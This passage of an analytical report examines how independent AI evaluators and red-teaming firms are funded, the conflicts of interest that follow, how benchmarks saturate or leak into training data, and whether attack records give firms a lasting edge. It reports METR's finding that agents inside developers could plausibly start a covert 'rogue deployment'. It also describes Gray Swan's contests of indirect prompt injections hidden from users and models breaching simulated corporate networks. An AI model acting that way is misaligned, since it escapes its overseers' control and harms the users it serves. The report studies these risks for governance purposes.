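When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Kolter, who heads the safety committee, stayed on the non-profit's board but did not join the board of the business it controls. That keeps him at some distance from OpenAI's shareholders but doesn't address his tie to Gray Swan. OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy in 2024, but no recusal rule specific to Gray Swan appears to be public. Such a rule could require Kolter to leave the discussion whenever OpenAI considers hiring Gray Swan or the committee relies on the firm's results. Gray Swan could also disclose the connection in every report on an OpenAI model.

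### Other ways to pay

Every alternative to "auditee pays" leaves the tester dependent on somebody:

| Who pays | Who chooses the tester | What it can afford | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company under test | The company | Most kinds of test, if the company wants them | Repeat business and access |
| Donors | The tester picks its projects; developers decide whether to take part | A few teams of specialists | Donors' priorities, and developers' models |
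| Government | The government institute does the work itself | A large permanent staff | Politics, and often voluntary access |
| Voluntary industry fund | The fund's managers | Potentially many tests | Companies' willingness to keep paying |
| Compulsory levy | A public or independent administrator | Potentially every test the law requires | The administrator and the legislature |
| Insurer | The insurer | Tests that cost a small part of the premium | The insurer's wish to win customers |

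Brundage and colleagues say evidence on how well these alternatives work is limited, and they recommend none of them yet. In January 2026 they called for urgent research and progress towards new payment models by the end of the year.

### Donations and free models

METR goes further than most testers to avoid developers' money. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It relies on donations from individuals and foundations, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, and has a small contract with the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU AI Act. It also refuses donations from employees of the companies that build the most advanced models, though it was once open to such gifts within limits.

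However, METR uses large amounts of free model access from developers, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering, and would otherwise need to raise much more money. In a fundraising appeal, METR listed free access among its conflicting incentives. It could pay for access to public models instead, but it could not buy access to models that developers use only internally, which may be the ones that matter most.

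In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) explain that free usage gives a tester less independence than a grant of the same value, because the provider can withdraw free usage at any time, whereas the tester controls a grant for as long as the funding lasts. Among the twelve African evaluation projects they examined, teams that designed their own tests but relied on other organisations' computing or models were at most partly independent. For example, the research community Masakhane translated two benchmarks into six African languages and tested models with free credits from OpenAI. It published its results independently, but OpenAI could have ended the work by cutting off access. The study rated each team's freedom but did not measure whether dependence had changed any findings.

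Developers may find it harder to avoid giving outside evaluators free access, because the EU's code of practice calls for it for the riskiest models, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Testers are safer with a rule like this than with a developer's goodwill, since a developer that withdrew access after a harsh report would have to explain why to a regulator.

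Miles Brundage, the former policy chief in Fortune's headline, is lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. His institute, AVERI, promotes audits and develops standards for them, but doesn't sell tests. It launched publicly in January 2026 with $7.5 million in donations towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff for two years, or about $460,000 per employee per year. The donors included the AI Underwriting Company, which would benefit if audits became common, and some non-executive employees of AI developers. AVERI therefore accepts a type of donation that METR refuses, although it has fewer findings that donors could bias.

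Donations can pay for excellent small teams, but probably not for a test of every important model. METR told donors that its main constraint was hiring, because it competes for staff with AI companies that pay extremely well. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that philanthropy is also unpredictable. Donors who give because they worry that AI might cause a catastrophe may lose interest in a tester that keeps finding little danger, which would push the tester towards alarming conclusions.

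### The silent exit in METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, shows how much a tester can learn while relying on donations for funding and developers' goodwill for access. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information, including how they used those models themselves. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on its own without anyone knowing.

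That conclusion was unflattering to the developers, so relying on their models evidently didn't stop METR from criticising them. But the project let companies withdraw without the public finding out.

If companies can withdraw silently, a report can mislead readers even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose six companies join a similar project, and the two with the worst results leave before publication. Readers would see four moderately reassuring results, have no way to know that two companies had left, and conclude that the industry is in better shape than it is. The option to leave silently probably helped METR recruit four rivals for a study that involved no fee and no legal compulsion. A tester could reduce the distortion by publishing how many companies withdrew but not their names, although readers might guess which ones because there are so few large developers.

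### Government institutes

Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and they put METR's staff at between 21 and 50. At the invented price of $450,000 per test, the institute's budget would cover more than 150 tests a year, though it also has to pay for research. The institute doesn't need developers as customers, and its staff keep their jobs whatever they conclude about a model.

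The British government's testing institute needs developers to cooperate, because they generally decide for themselves whether to share an unreleased model. The institute also answers to ministers, who may want the same developers to build data centres in Britain. A new government could cut its budget or tell it to study different risks. Tests by a government institute may be trusted less abroad, especially where people suspect that it favours its own country's companies.

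A regulator can choose the tester without paying for the test. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a bank or another regulated company to undergo a review by an independent "skilled person". Kalkar and colleagues note that either the regulator or the company may appoint the reviewer, and that the company pays in both cases. A reviewer appointed by the regulator has much less reason to please the company, and taxpayers still pay almost nothing.

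### Pooled funds and levies

Tech Policy Press published a proposal for developers to pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together and supply the first money. A tester paid by the fund would have less to fear from angering any one developer. But the Forum is the large developers' industry body, and it supports third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves developers a lot of discretion. If several members disliked the fund's reports, they could stop contributing.

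Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions to remove posts from its social networks, is paid from a fund that partly protects it from pressure by Meta. Meta put $130 million for six years into an irrevocable trust, and board members' contracts are with the trust, not Meta. Meta therefore can't punish an unwelcome decision by stopping next month's pay. But the board relies on Meta to top up the trust, so it still has a long-term reason to care about Meta's goodwill.

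Kalkar and colleagues want a law requiring AI companies to pay into a fund for evaluations, with fees that scale with the number and complexity of each company's evaluations. A separate administrator would run the fund, and neither companies nor testers would help govern it. For each evaluation, qualified testers would submit a plan, and a committee would check their skills and security before comparing prices. The company could object to a tester with a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it could not choose its own. The tester would receive its fee in stages, and neither a good result nor a long list of faults would increase it.

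The fund would also reserve money for repeat tests, which neither the company nor the original tester could veto. Like the repeated readings in Gujarat, these tests would make a lenient tester more likely to be caught. Two of the paper's authors, Kalkar and Chowdhury, work for Humane Intelligence, which could bid for evaluations under such a scheme.

The proposal goes further than the American accounting system it partly copies. American companies pay compulsory fees for the public board that oversees auditors, but they still choose and pay the auditors themselves. A closer precedent is the fee drug companies pay towards the US regulator's review of their clinical trials. The regulator's own staff do the review, so the fees don't create a market for private testers.

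A levy could raise enough money. The 240 evaluations a year in the earlier illustration of the EU code would cost $108 million at $450,000 each, which is about 0.1% of revenue if the developers together had $100 billion. Politics is the greater difficulty, because a legislature has to pass the law and then not interfere with the administrator. Testers would also depend on one large buyer. An administrator that always picked familiar firms could shut out new ones with better methods, so Kalkar and colleagues suggest rotating assignments among qualified testers.

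### Payment by insurers

Brundage and colleagues see insurers as natural buyers of audits, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. It therefore has no use for a report that makes a system look safer than it is. An insurer that hired the same tester for many customers could also compare the tester's findings with later claims, which would make a lenient tester more likely to be caught.

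The premium limits what an insurer can spend on testing. In the earlier example, the bank paid £90,000 a year to insure its customer-service agent. If the insurer set aside 5% of that for testing, it would have £4,500, about enough for a few days of a tester's time. At the same 5%, a limited audit of a developer, which costs $300,000 to $600,000, would need a premium of $6 million to $12 million. Small policies could fund automated tests but little expert work.

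Insurers also have their own interests. An insurer may hire a quick and lenient tester if a stricter one would drive the bank to a competitor. It also has little reason to investigate harm that its policy doesn't cover. If a policy pays at most £10 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident costs £10 million or £10 billion. Governments worry about developers' models partly because they could cause very large accidents, so payment by insurers suits testing the bank's agent better than testing a model for biological weapons risks.

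### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1 is a voluntary standard for testers who want to call themselves independent. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing and research organisations, published it in December 2025. METR, SecureBio and AVERI were among the forum's founding members. The standard sets "minimum operating conditions" for access, resources, the tester's control over its analysis, and openness about methods.

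The standard allows developers to pay testers but bars payment that depends on the results. It also requires testers to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. SecureBio asks some commercial clients to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no money from others. It states in every public report which arrangement applied.

To be autonomous, testers must be free to choose their methods and interpret their results. SecureBio writes its own public reports and shows them to the developer first. The developer can ask it to remove confidential business information but can't have an unfavourable finding removed. If a deletion affects the conclusions, SecureBio tells readers. These terms give the tester more freedom than the published excerpts from OpenAI's contracts, which require written approval to publish. SecureBio has still published its own report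 on at least one OpenAI model.

A tester can also protect itself from pressure by setting the rules early. UMass Chan Medical School, which assesses AI systems for medical use, says in *Independence and Safeguards* that it locks its clinical scenarios and scoring criteria before anyone looks at a system's answers. This prevents an assessor who wants to help the applicant from lowering the pass mark after seeing a bad result. The applicant can correct facts but doesn't control the ratings.

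Even simple disclosure would improve on past practice. *Audit Cards* (2025) reviewed existing evaluation reports and found that most left out the testers' conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. Disclosing a conflict lets readers give the report less weight, though it doesn't remove the conflict.

Testers wrote AEF-1 for themselves, and Brundage and colleagues still want a separate body to accredit auditors and inspect their work. AEF-1 also doesn't stop a tester from hoping for the next contract, which is why Brundage and colleagues accept that banning result-based fees isn't enough.

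### Testers inside the developer's offices

Closer contact with developers makes independence harder to protect. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring outside evaluators into their companies with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators should be able to see more than testers who get a model for two weeks. They will also work every day beside the people whose decisions they judge, and the company will control much of what they can see.

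*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests two protections that nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and auditors already use. Rotating evaluators between reviews stops them from growing too familiar with one company. Requiring a cooling-off period before an evaluator can join the developer or one of its competitors makes it harder to use a review to win a job, which matters because developers can offer testers much higher pay. The paper also warns developers against controlling an evaluator's notes and records too tightly.

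The field has few experts, so a strict cooling-off period could exclude most of the people who understand how a developer trains its models. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of a developer work on narrow technical questions but not lead the audit. They also say lead auditors should hold no shares in the company they audit.

### Limits on revenue from one client

A testing firm can also reduce the pressure by having many customers. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. If every client paid the same amount, a firm would need at least ten clients to stay within a 10% limit and at least seven to stay within 15%.

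Few AI testers could work for developers and stay within such a limit. Suppose one developer buys four tests a year at $450,000 each, or $1.8 million. At a 10% limit, the testing firm would need at least $18 million in yearly revenue. A firm with $5 million could sell that developer only one test a year. The limit would therefore favour large accounting and security firms over specialists who may be better at the work, because even a big AI client is a small part of a large firm's business.

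Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, because so few companies develop the most advanced models. They also point out that a firm could stay below the threshold more easily if it served other AI companies or did work besides auditing. Banks and software companies could supply that revenue. Consulting for the developers would not help, because it would make the firm more dependent on the companies it audits.

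## Does a library of tests give a firm a lasting advantage?

A testing firm with many clients depends less on any one of them and can spread the cost of its test library across them. The library is its stock of reusable tasks, simulated environments and scoring methods. A library is expensive to build but cheap to run, so a firm that already owns a good one can charge less than a new rival. But models now improve so quickly that many tests lose most of their value within two years, and the firm then has to pay to replace them.

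### Why a library is worth owning

Few people can write questions that are hard enough to test AI models. Florian Brand, an engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained* that test makers began with undergraduates, moved on to doctoral students, and now look for leading experts in each field. Even these experts sometimes make small mistakes, which the models catch.

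People also have to attempt the tasks, so that customers can compare a model's performance with a person's. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, estimated the cost in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026). If two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, the work takes 3,200 hours and easily costs $1 million, or about $310 an hour, not including the cost of writing the tasks. In 2024 many academics were shocked that GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, had cost about $100,000.

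Running a finished test costs much less than creating one. In autumn 2026, several leading models cost about $16 to $32 per test on the Vals Index, a combined score published by the benchmark company Vals AI, according to its *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*. At $32 each, 450 tests would cost $14,400. The owner can then run the same tests for another developer if its contracts allow.

Old scores have some value too, because a new score is more useful when readers can compare it with many others. Vals published 134 results on CorpFin, a test of questions about long loan agreements. A new rival could write better questions and run today's models on them, but it couldn't test models that developers have withdrawn, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is on Vals's list. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also marked the answers until November 2025, when Vals had to switch to a newer model, according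 to Vals AI's *CorpFin*. If the new marker is stricter, models tested since then will look worse than they are unless Vals marks the old answers again.

### Vals AI's library

Vals AI, founded in 2024, tests whether models can do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. It divides most of its tests into three parts. An open sample lets people see what the questions are like. Companies can license a larger private set to check their own models. Vals bases its published scores only on the remaining questions, which it never shares.

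| Vals test | Open sample, or free on request | For licence or sale | Hidden | Best score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent v2 | 27 | 450 | 450 | 65.4% (autumn 2026) | In use |
| CorpFin | 20 | 340 | 858 | 73.2% (August 2026) | Retired |
| TaxEval | 20 | 300 | 1,223 | 80.4% (September 2026) | Retired |

Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) tests models on problems for a junior investment banker, such as working out how quickly two retail chains sell their inventory. The model has two hours and six tools, including a calculator and a search of US company filings. Three language models grade the answer against a list of facts and figures, some of which are "dealbreakers". An answer that gets a dealbreaker wrong scores zero. Vals runs each model three times and averages the scores.

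Model developers pay Vals to test their models. Vals's chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, compares them to students who pay the College Board to take the SAT, an American university entrance exam, according to Inc. Russia. The comparison explains why a customer would pay for a result it can't control. But Vals could lose a lot of revenue if one large developer left, whereas one student's fee makes no difference to the College Board. Most students also take the exam only a few times, while developers keep returning with new models and can learn from every result.

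Vals also sells its software to businesses, charging subscriptions and fees based on how much they test. Sacra's *Vals AI* describes the public rankings as a way to win these customers' trust rather than a direct source of revenue. In that case, a public test can pay for itself even if nobody buys access to it, as long as potential software customers still take its scores seriously.

In August 2026 Vals raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million. *Series A* (Krishnan, 2026) puts the company's revenue growth at "8x compared with all of 2025" but gives no amount. If Vals had revenue of $500,000 in 2025, eight times that is $4 million, and the valuation was 100 times revenue. If it had $2 million, the valuation was 25 times revenue. The growth rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the size of the business, which had about 25 employees.

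### Models reach the top of the scale

A test stops being useful when most good models score about the same, which can happen well below 100%. *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vals replaced CorpFin in its rankings in May 2026 because the test no longer separated models well enough. Li, Li and colleagues work at a16z, the venture capital firm that led the August investment in Vals. By August the ten best CorpFin results were within five points of each other. With 858 questions, each score has a typical random error of about 1.5 points, so the 1.4-point gap between first and second place could easily have been luck.

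Vals AI's *TaxEval* had an even clearer problem. Claude Opus 5, which led the CorpFin ranking in August 2026, scored 75.1%, and a version of GPT-4o from November 2024 scored 74.5%. Models had improved enormously between those releases, but a customer using TaxEval to choose between the two would have seen a difference of only 0.6 points.

Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many academic subjects, left models more room to improve. The best score was 8% in January 2025, according to Phan and colleagues' *Humanity's Last Exam*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, though it could use tools, which may account for part of the increase. The test's makers have also issued a refined set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, but Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 68% on it by October, according to Artificial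 Analysis' *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026). Removing faulty questions makes a test more accurate but doesn't necessarily give models more room to improve.

The UK AI Security Institute's simulated company networks became too easy as tests within months. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended one. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reports that by 1 December both models had compromised the institute's hardest network, unaided, in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The two newer models ran without safeguards, faced no active defenders, and had extra access at the start because of a setup error, so a real company's network might have been harder to break into. Still, a test with a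 single goal can go from too hard to too easy between one model and the next.

This is a particular problem for firms that test for dangerous abilities, because their customers often want evidence of what a model can't do. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early 2026, it passed more than 80% of METR's tasks. METR's best estimate was that it could do tasks that took people about 12 hours, but the uncertainty range extended to 60 hours. Too few harder tasks were left to show where its ability ended. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* predicts that by mid-2027, if progress continues, no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will rule out dangerous capabilities.

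### Answers leak into training data

Developers train models on text and code from the internet, so a model may already have seen the answers to a public test. SWE-bench Verified is a public test that has models repair faults in open-source software, then runs automatic checks on each repair. To create it, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from an older test, with three engineers on each problem, and kept 500. After its release in August 2024, it became a standard measure of coding ability.

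OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had used GPT-5 to question three models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI itself, about the test's problems. All three gave details that they must have seen in training. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced one of the original fixes exactly.

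The test also had many faulty checks. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its older models had failed to solve consistently, with at least six engineers examining each. It found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole test, mostly checks that rejected correct repairs. A model that repaired everything correctly without having seen the answers might therefore score only about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left almost no room to measure improvement. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the test "Flawed".

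OpenAI wants more privately written tests, which should help firms that have libraries of hidden tests, but it also writes such tests itself. A hidden test can still leak, because the tester often has to send the questions to the developer's computers. A contract can forbid the developer to train on them, but probably only a new set of similar questions would reveal whether it did. Scale AI, which sells data and tests to developers, wrote a new set of school-level maths problems partly for this purpose. According to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, it found signs that some well-known models had been fitted too closely to an older public set.

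### Scores help developers prepare

A developer can learn to do well on a hidden test without seeing any of the questions. Vals publishes scores for nine kinds of question in Finance Agent v2. In June 2026 the best models scored more than 70% on three of them but 23% on financial modelling. A developer that reads those results knows what to work on. It can also license the 450 private questions. Vals says scores on these correlate with scores on the hidden set. The developer can then train its model, buy another test and keep the changes that raised the score.

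Developers can wear out a test without cheating. Krishnan says AI progresses by "hill-climbing", which means choosing a measure, finding the model's weaknesses and improving the model against that measure. The developer's model may become better at financial modelling in general, or only at answering questions in Vals's style, in which case the score exaggerates its ability. Either way, its score gets closer to the maximum, so a test that helps customers improve also needs replacing sooner.

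Vals AI released Finance Agent v2 in May 2026. The best score on the test rose from 57.9% in June to 65.4% in autumn, or about 2 points a month. At that pace it would reach 80%, the level at which Vals retired TaxEval, around May 2027, so the test would have lasted about a year.

Vals limits how often anyone can run its private tests, according to Li and colleagues. This makes it harder to learn from repeated scores, but Vals can't charge for the runs it refuses. It could use separate sets of hidden questions for paid private tests and public rankings, which would protect the rankings but require more questions.

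### How long would a $2 million library last?

METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a set of mostly software tasks, the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and had reached 27 hours for the best public models.

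In an invented example, a firm writes tasks eight times longer than the best models can manage today, or 216 hours each. Eight is three doublings, so models will complete half of these tasks after 3 × 3.6 = 10.8 months. For any length of task:

months until models complete half = 3.6 × log₂(task length ÷ current time horizon)

After 10.8 months, the firm could still use the tasks to rank models, and probably could for several more months. But it could no longer use them to show that the best models were far from being able to do such work, which is what a customer worried about dangerous abilities wants to know.

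Suppose the library cost $2 million. If a firm has five customers in those 10.8 months, each has to cover $400,000 of that. At the $450,000 fee from the earlier examples, this leaves $50,000 per customer for staff, computing and profit, so the firm would almost certainly lose money. A firm with twenty customers needs only $100,000 from each, which leaves $350,000. It could halve its price and still have $125,000 left per customer, which would make it very hard for a new firm with few customers to compete.

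The firm with twenty customers is better off because it has more customers, not because it built its library earlier. Its tests wear out just as quickly as its rival's, and it then has to spend another $2 million to replace them. The market for advanced tests may not even have twenty customers, since the EU's strictest duties probably cover 5 to 15 developers. A developer that releases four models a year could buy three or four tests from the same library, but each test would give it another chance to learn what earns a high score.

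The firm could write longer tasks, but the costs rise quickly. The table shows the cost of having two people attempt each of 50 tasks, at the rate of about $310 an hour implied by the METR employee's estimate.

| Task length, compared with 27 hours | Months until models complete half | Months left if building takes six months | Cost of the human attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (54 hours) | 3.6 | 0 | $1.7 million |
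| 4 times (108 hours) | 7.2 | 1.2 | $3.4 million |
| 8 times (216 hours) | 10.8 | 4.8 | $6.8 million |
| 16 times (432 hours) | 14.4 | 8.4 | $13.5 million |

Each doubling of task length adds 3.6 months to a task's useful life and doubles the cost of the human attempts. The hypothetical $2 million would pay for human attempts at about 14 tasks of 216 hours each, with nothing left for writing the tasks. A firm could save money by estimating how long the tasks take people instead of measuring it, but its results would be less convincing. Taking six months to build the tasks would also use up more than half their useful life.

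These figures may be too pessimistic for tests of messier work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's estimates greatly exaggerate the length of real tasks models can do, citing data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. If so, a test made from real work should last longer than one made from neat problems with checkable answers. METR itself found models weaker on tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But answers to such tasks are also harder to grade, so a firm may spend less on replacing questions and more on paying graders.

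### Hidden tests are harder to check

Keeping a test secret hides its answers from developers, but it also prevents outsiders from finding its faults. OpenAI found dozens of faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified even though three engineers had reviewed every one. Any other company could have done the same audit because the problems were public. Nobody outside Vals can audit CorpFin's hidden questions, so when the best models stall at 73%, an outsider can't tell whether they are failing hard questions or giving correct answers that the test marks as wrong.

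The open samples help only a little. If one in twenty of Finance Agent v2's questions were faulty, someone who examined all 27 open ones would still have a 25% chance of finding no faults. Vals has published a paper about the test and the software that gives models their tools, so outsiders can examine its methods. It could also let an independent reviewer inspect some hidden questions in confidence. Publishing the hidden questions from retired tests would let outsiders check years of old scores, but rivals could then copy the questions' design.

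Vals gains credibility from the people who help it write and mark tests. For its first legal study, law firms including Reed Smith and Fisher Phillips set the tasks, and Cognia, a legal services company, supplied lawyers to attempt them (Artificial Lawyer, *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025). For a later study of legal research, Vals planned to have law librarians and independent lawyers mark the answers for accuracy, authoritativeness and appropriateness (Ambrogi, *Vals AI issues open call for vendors*, 2025).

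Some of Vals's partners have more at stake. Four companies that sell web search to AI developers are partners in a Vals index that compares such services, though Vals says it runs the tests independently. NextLadder Ventures invested in Vals in August, and three months later the two released a benchmark of financial advice, which NextLadder describes in *Leading AI Models Still Missing Critical Details When Giving Financial Advice* (2026). Neither arrangement shows that a score is wrong, but Vals has a harder time proving its scores are accurate when the test questions are hidden.

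Companies can also decline to take part. The market leaders were missing from Vals's October 2025 report on legal research tools, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. The report could not have helped a law firm choose between those leaders, however good its questions were. The tests also took place in July, so some of the products had probably changed by the time the results came out.

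### What outlasts the questions

Simulated environments can outlast the tasks inside them. The UK AI Security Institute could presumably correct the setup error in its hardest network, add active defenders and test the same models again. When Vals wrote harder questions for Finance Agent, it kept the previous version's tools and added a calculator and a source of share prices. Reusing software saves work, but the software offers limited protection from competitors. Vals has released much of its software for free, including a system for running large numbers of tests, according to Vals AI's *About Vals*.

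A firm can also keep its scoring method when it changes the questions. Vals can use its dealbreaker rule in next year's finance test, or in a test of medical advice. But when developers withdraw the models that apply the rule, Vals has to replace them and check that the new ones mark in the same way. Competitors can copy a published method, but customers have less reason to trust scores from a method the firm keeps secret.

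A measurement of how long a task takes people stays accurate when better AI models come out, but it becomes less useful once models can do much longer tasks. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time-horizon estimate took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The best models can now do much longer ones, so METR has to pay people to attempt new tasks.

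A network of experts is probably a firm's longest-lasting advantage. A lawyer who wrote good questions for last year's test can write harder ones for the next, and already knows how the marking works. Sacra thinks general software companies may struggle to copy Vals's tests in specialist fields without similar contacts. But a law firm that helped Vals may also be free to help a rival or a developer. Expert work also remains expensive, and Sacra warns that Vals may end up earning much of its revenue from custom projects, which need new expert work for each customer and so benefit less from reusing tests.

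Vals has found a cheaper way to write coding tests. Its Vals Smith product turns past changes to a customer's own code into tasks, with hidden checks to grade the models' work. If the code is private, models are less likely to have seen the answers, and each change the customer's engineers make provides material for new tasks. The customer can use the results to choose a model for its own work, but can't compare them with another company's results, because each company has a different test.

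AI models can't yet replace the people who design the tests. METR asked models to write new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. If models learn to write good tests, it will be cheap for established firms to replace worn-out libraries, but also for new firms to build their first ones.

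## Does a record of past attacks give a firm a lasting advantage?

A firm that attacks AI systems builds up attack records, which describe each attempt to make a system misbehave and its outcome. The firm can repeat old attacks on a new model, as Vals repeats its tests, or train software on the records to devise new attacks or block attacks.

Investors think such records give a firm a growing lead. Madrona, a venture capital firm that co-led an investment in Gray Swan, argues in *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* that Gray Swan's advantage grows each quarter its contests continue. Eric Levine of Apax Digital, which invested in the security firm Alice, makes the same case in an Alice press release (2026): "The loop gets stronger with every observed attack and every new customer."

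A record of past attacks gives a firm a lasting advantage only if attacks found on one model also work on other models and on later ones, customers let the firm reuse what it finds, and rivals can't produce similar records cheaply. The argument for an advantage is that more customers and contestants give the firm more attack records, which improve its product and win it more customers. Unless those conditions hold, a competitor could start the same process a year later and catch up.

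### When learning from customers protects a firm

The economists Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model two firms that improve their products by learning from customers. In the simplest version, a product's value to a customer is:

value = s + f(min(N, L))

Here s is what the product would be worth without any customer data, N is the number of periods in which the firm has won the market, and f is the value of what it has learned. L is the point after which more data adds nothing.

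A firm that wins customers in one period learns from them, gains a bigger advantage and keeps winning, as the investors say. But once both firms have learned all they can from customers, the one offering more total value wins, regardless of which started first. An entrant with less data can also win before then if it has more left to learn, because each new customer improves its product more and it can therefore afford to charge less.

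In a later article, *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright give a less formal list of conditions. Data protects a firm if it adds a lot of value, stays relevant, has few substitutes, and leads to improvements that rivals can't easily copy. Data gives little protection to a smart thermostat maker, because a thermostat learns a household's habits quickly and a rival's would soon work just as well. It gives more protection to a company that makes driver-assistance software, because rare events such as dust storms can kill people and the company needs a great deal of driving data to cover them.

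Small gains in accuracy are probably valuable in protection against attacks, as they are in driver assistance. If a bank's customer-service agent faces 1,000 attacks a year, a filter that stops 99% of them lets ten through, and one that stops 99.9% lets one through. The bank may therefore pay much more for the second filter.

Casado and Lauten (2019), in *The Empty Promise of Data Moats*, are more sceptical. They write from experience at the venture capital firm a16z, and their main example is a chatbot that answers customers' questions. A modest number of transcripts covered the common questions, but most of the other questions were unusual, and some came up only once. Once the data covered about 40% of questions, collecting more brought no advantage. They argue that new data generally becomes more expensive to find and less useful, while old data goes out of date.

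They make an exception for data from sources that are scarce or unwilling to deal with several suppliers. A supplier that passes a demanding security review may also gain access that its rivals lack. Both conditions apply to developers' unreleased models, so a firm that attacks those models may be better protected from competitors than most companies that collect data.

### Gray Swan's contests

Carnegie Mellon professors Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson founded Gray Swan in 2023 and launched its contest platform in September 2024. Contestants usually don't know which model they are attacking. Developers and government institutes sponsor the larger contests.

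Detailed results are available for two of these contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first, held in spring 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a later one on instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

| | Spring 2025 contest | Hidden-instructions contest |
|---|---|---|
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
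| Contestants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per successful attack | $2.77 | $4.63 |

The prize money per success rose by two-thirds, as Casado and Lauten would expect. But the contests had different rules, and the later one also required contestants to hide the attack from the user. The figures exclude the cost of running the models and judging the results.

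Successful attacks cost Gray Swan little because contestants do much of the work for low pay. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes Kameron Bettridge, a security engineer at a games company, who earned $10,000 after entering more than 1,000 challenges in nearly a year. Sponsors also cover prizes. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan began a contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the developer Reflection AI. Gray Swan said it had awarded about the same amount in all its contests up to August 2025.

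Gray Swan says the platform has produced more than a million "high-quality" attack records, which it uses to train Shade, its testing software, and Cygnal, its protection software (Link, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, 2026). The two contests in the table together produced only about 71,000 successful attacks, so most of the million records must be failed attempts or come from elsewhere, such as private contests. Failed attempts can still help train a filter, since it has to recognise attacks whether or not they would have worked.

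Many records also repeat the same ideas. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts in their contest into 27 strategies. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. But contestants kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest, so they were not running out of attacks that worked. No public experiment appears to compare Shade or Cygnal with versions trained on fewer records, which would be the best test of the second premise.

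In May 2026 Gray Swan had more than 20 customers, including developers and large companies. Forbes reports that developers provided most of its revenue and that investors valued the company at $200 million. Madrona says Gray Swan's annual recurring revenue grew more than tenfold in two quarters but, like Vals, gives no amount.

It is hard to tell how many of these customers came because of the records. OpenAI became Gray Swan's first customer less than a month after the company's launch, when Gray Swan could not have had many contest records. Forbes attributes the company's early success with developers to its founders' research on attacking models. Snowflake, a data company that tests its own agents with Gray Swan's software, is also a business partner, and its venture arm has invested in Gray Swan.

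### Alice's archive

Alice, formerly ActiveFence, started with a different kind of record, an archive called Rabbit Hole of the fraud, extremism and coordinated manipulation it has tracked on the internet since 2018. Its customers include Google, Meta, TikTok and Amazon. Alice writes tests based on attacks it has observed, uses the tests to adjust its filters, and learns from how customers' models behave in use.

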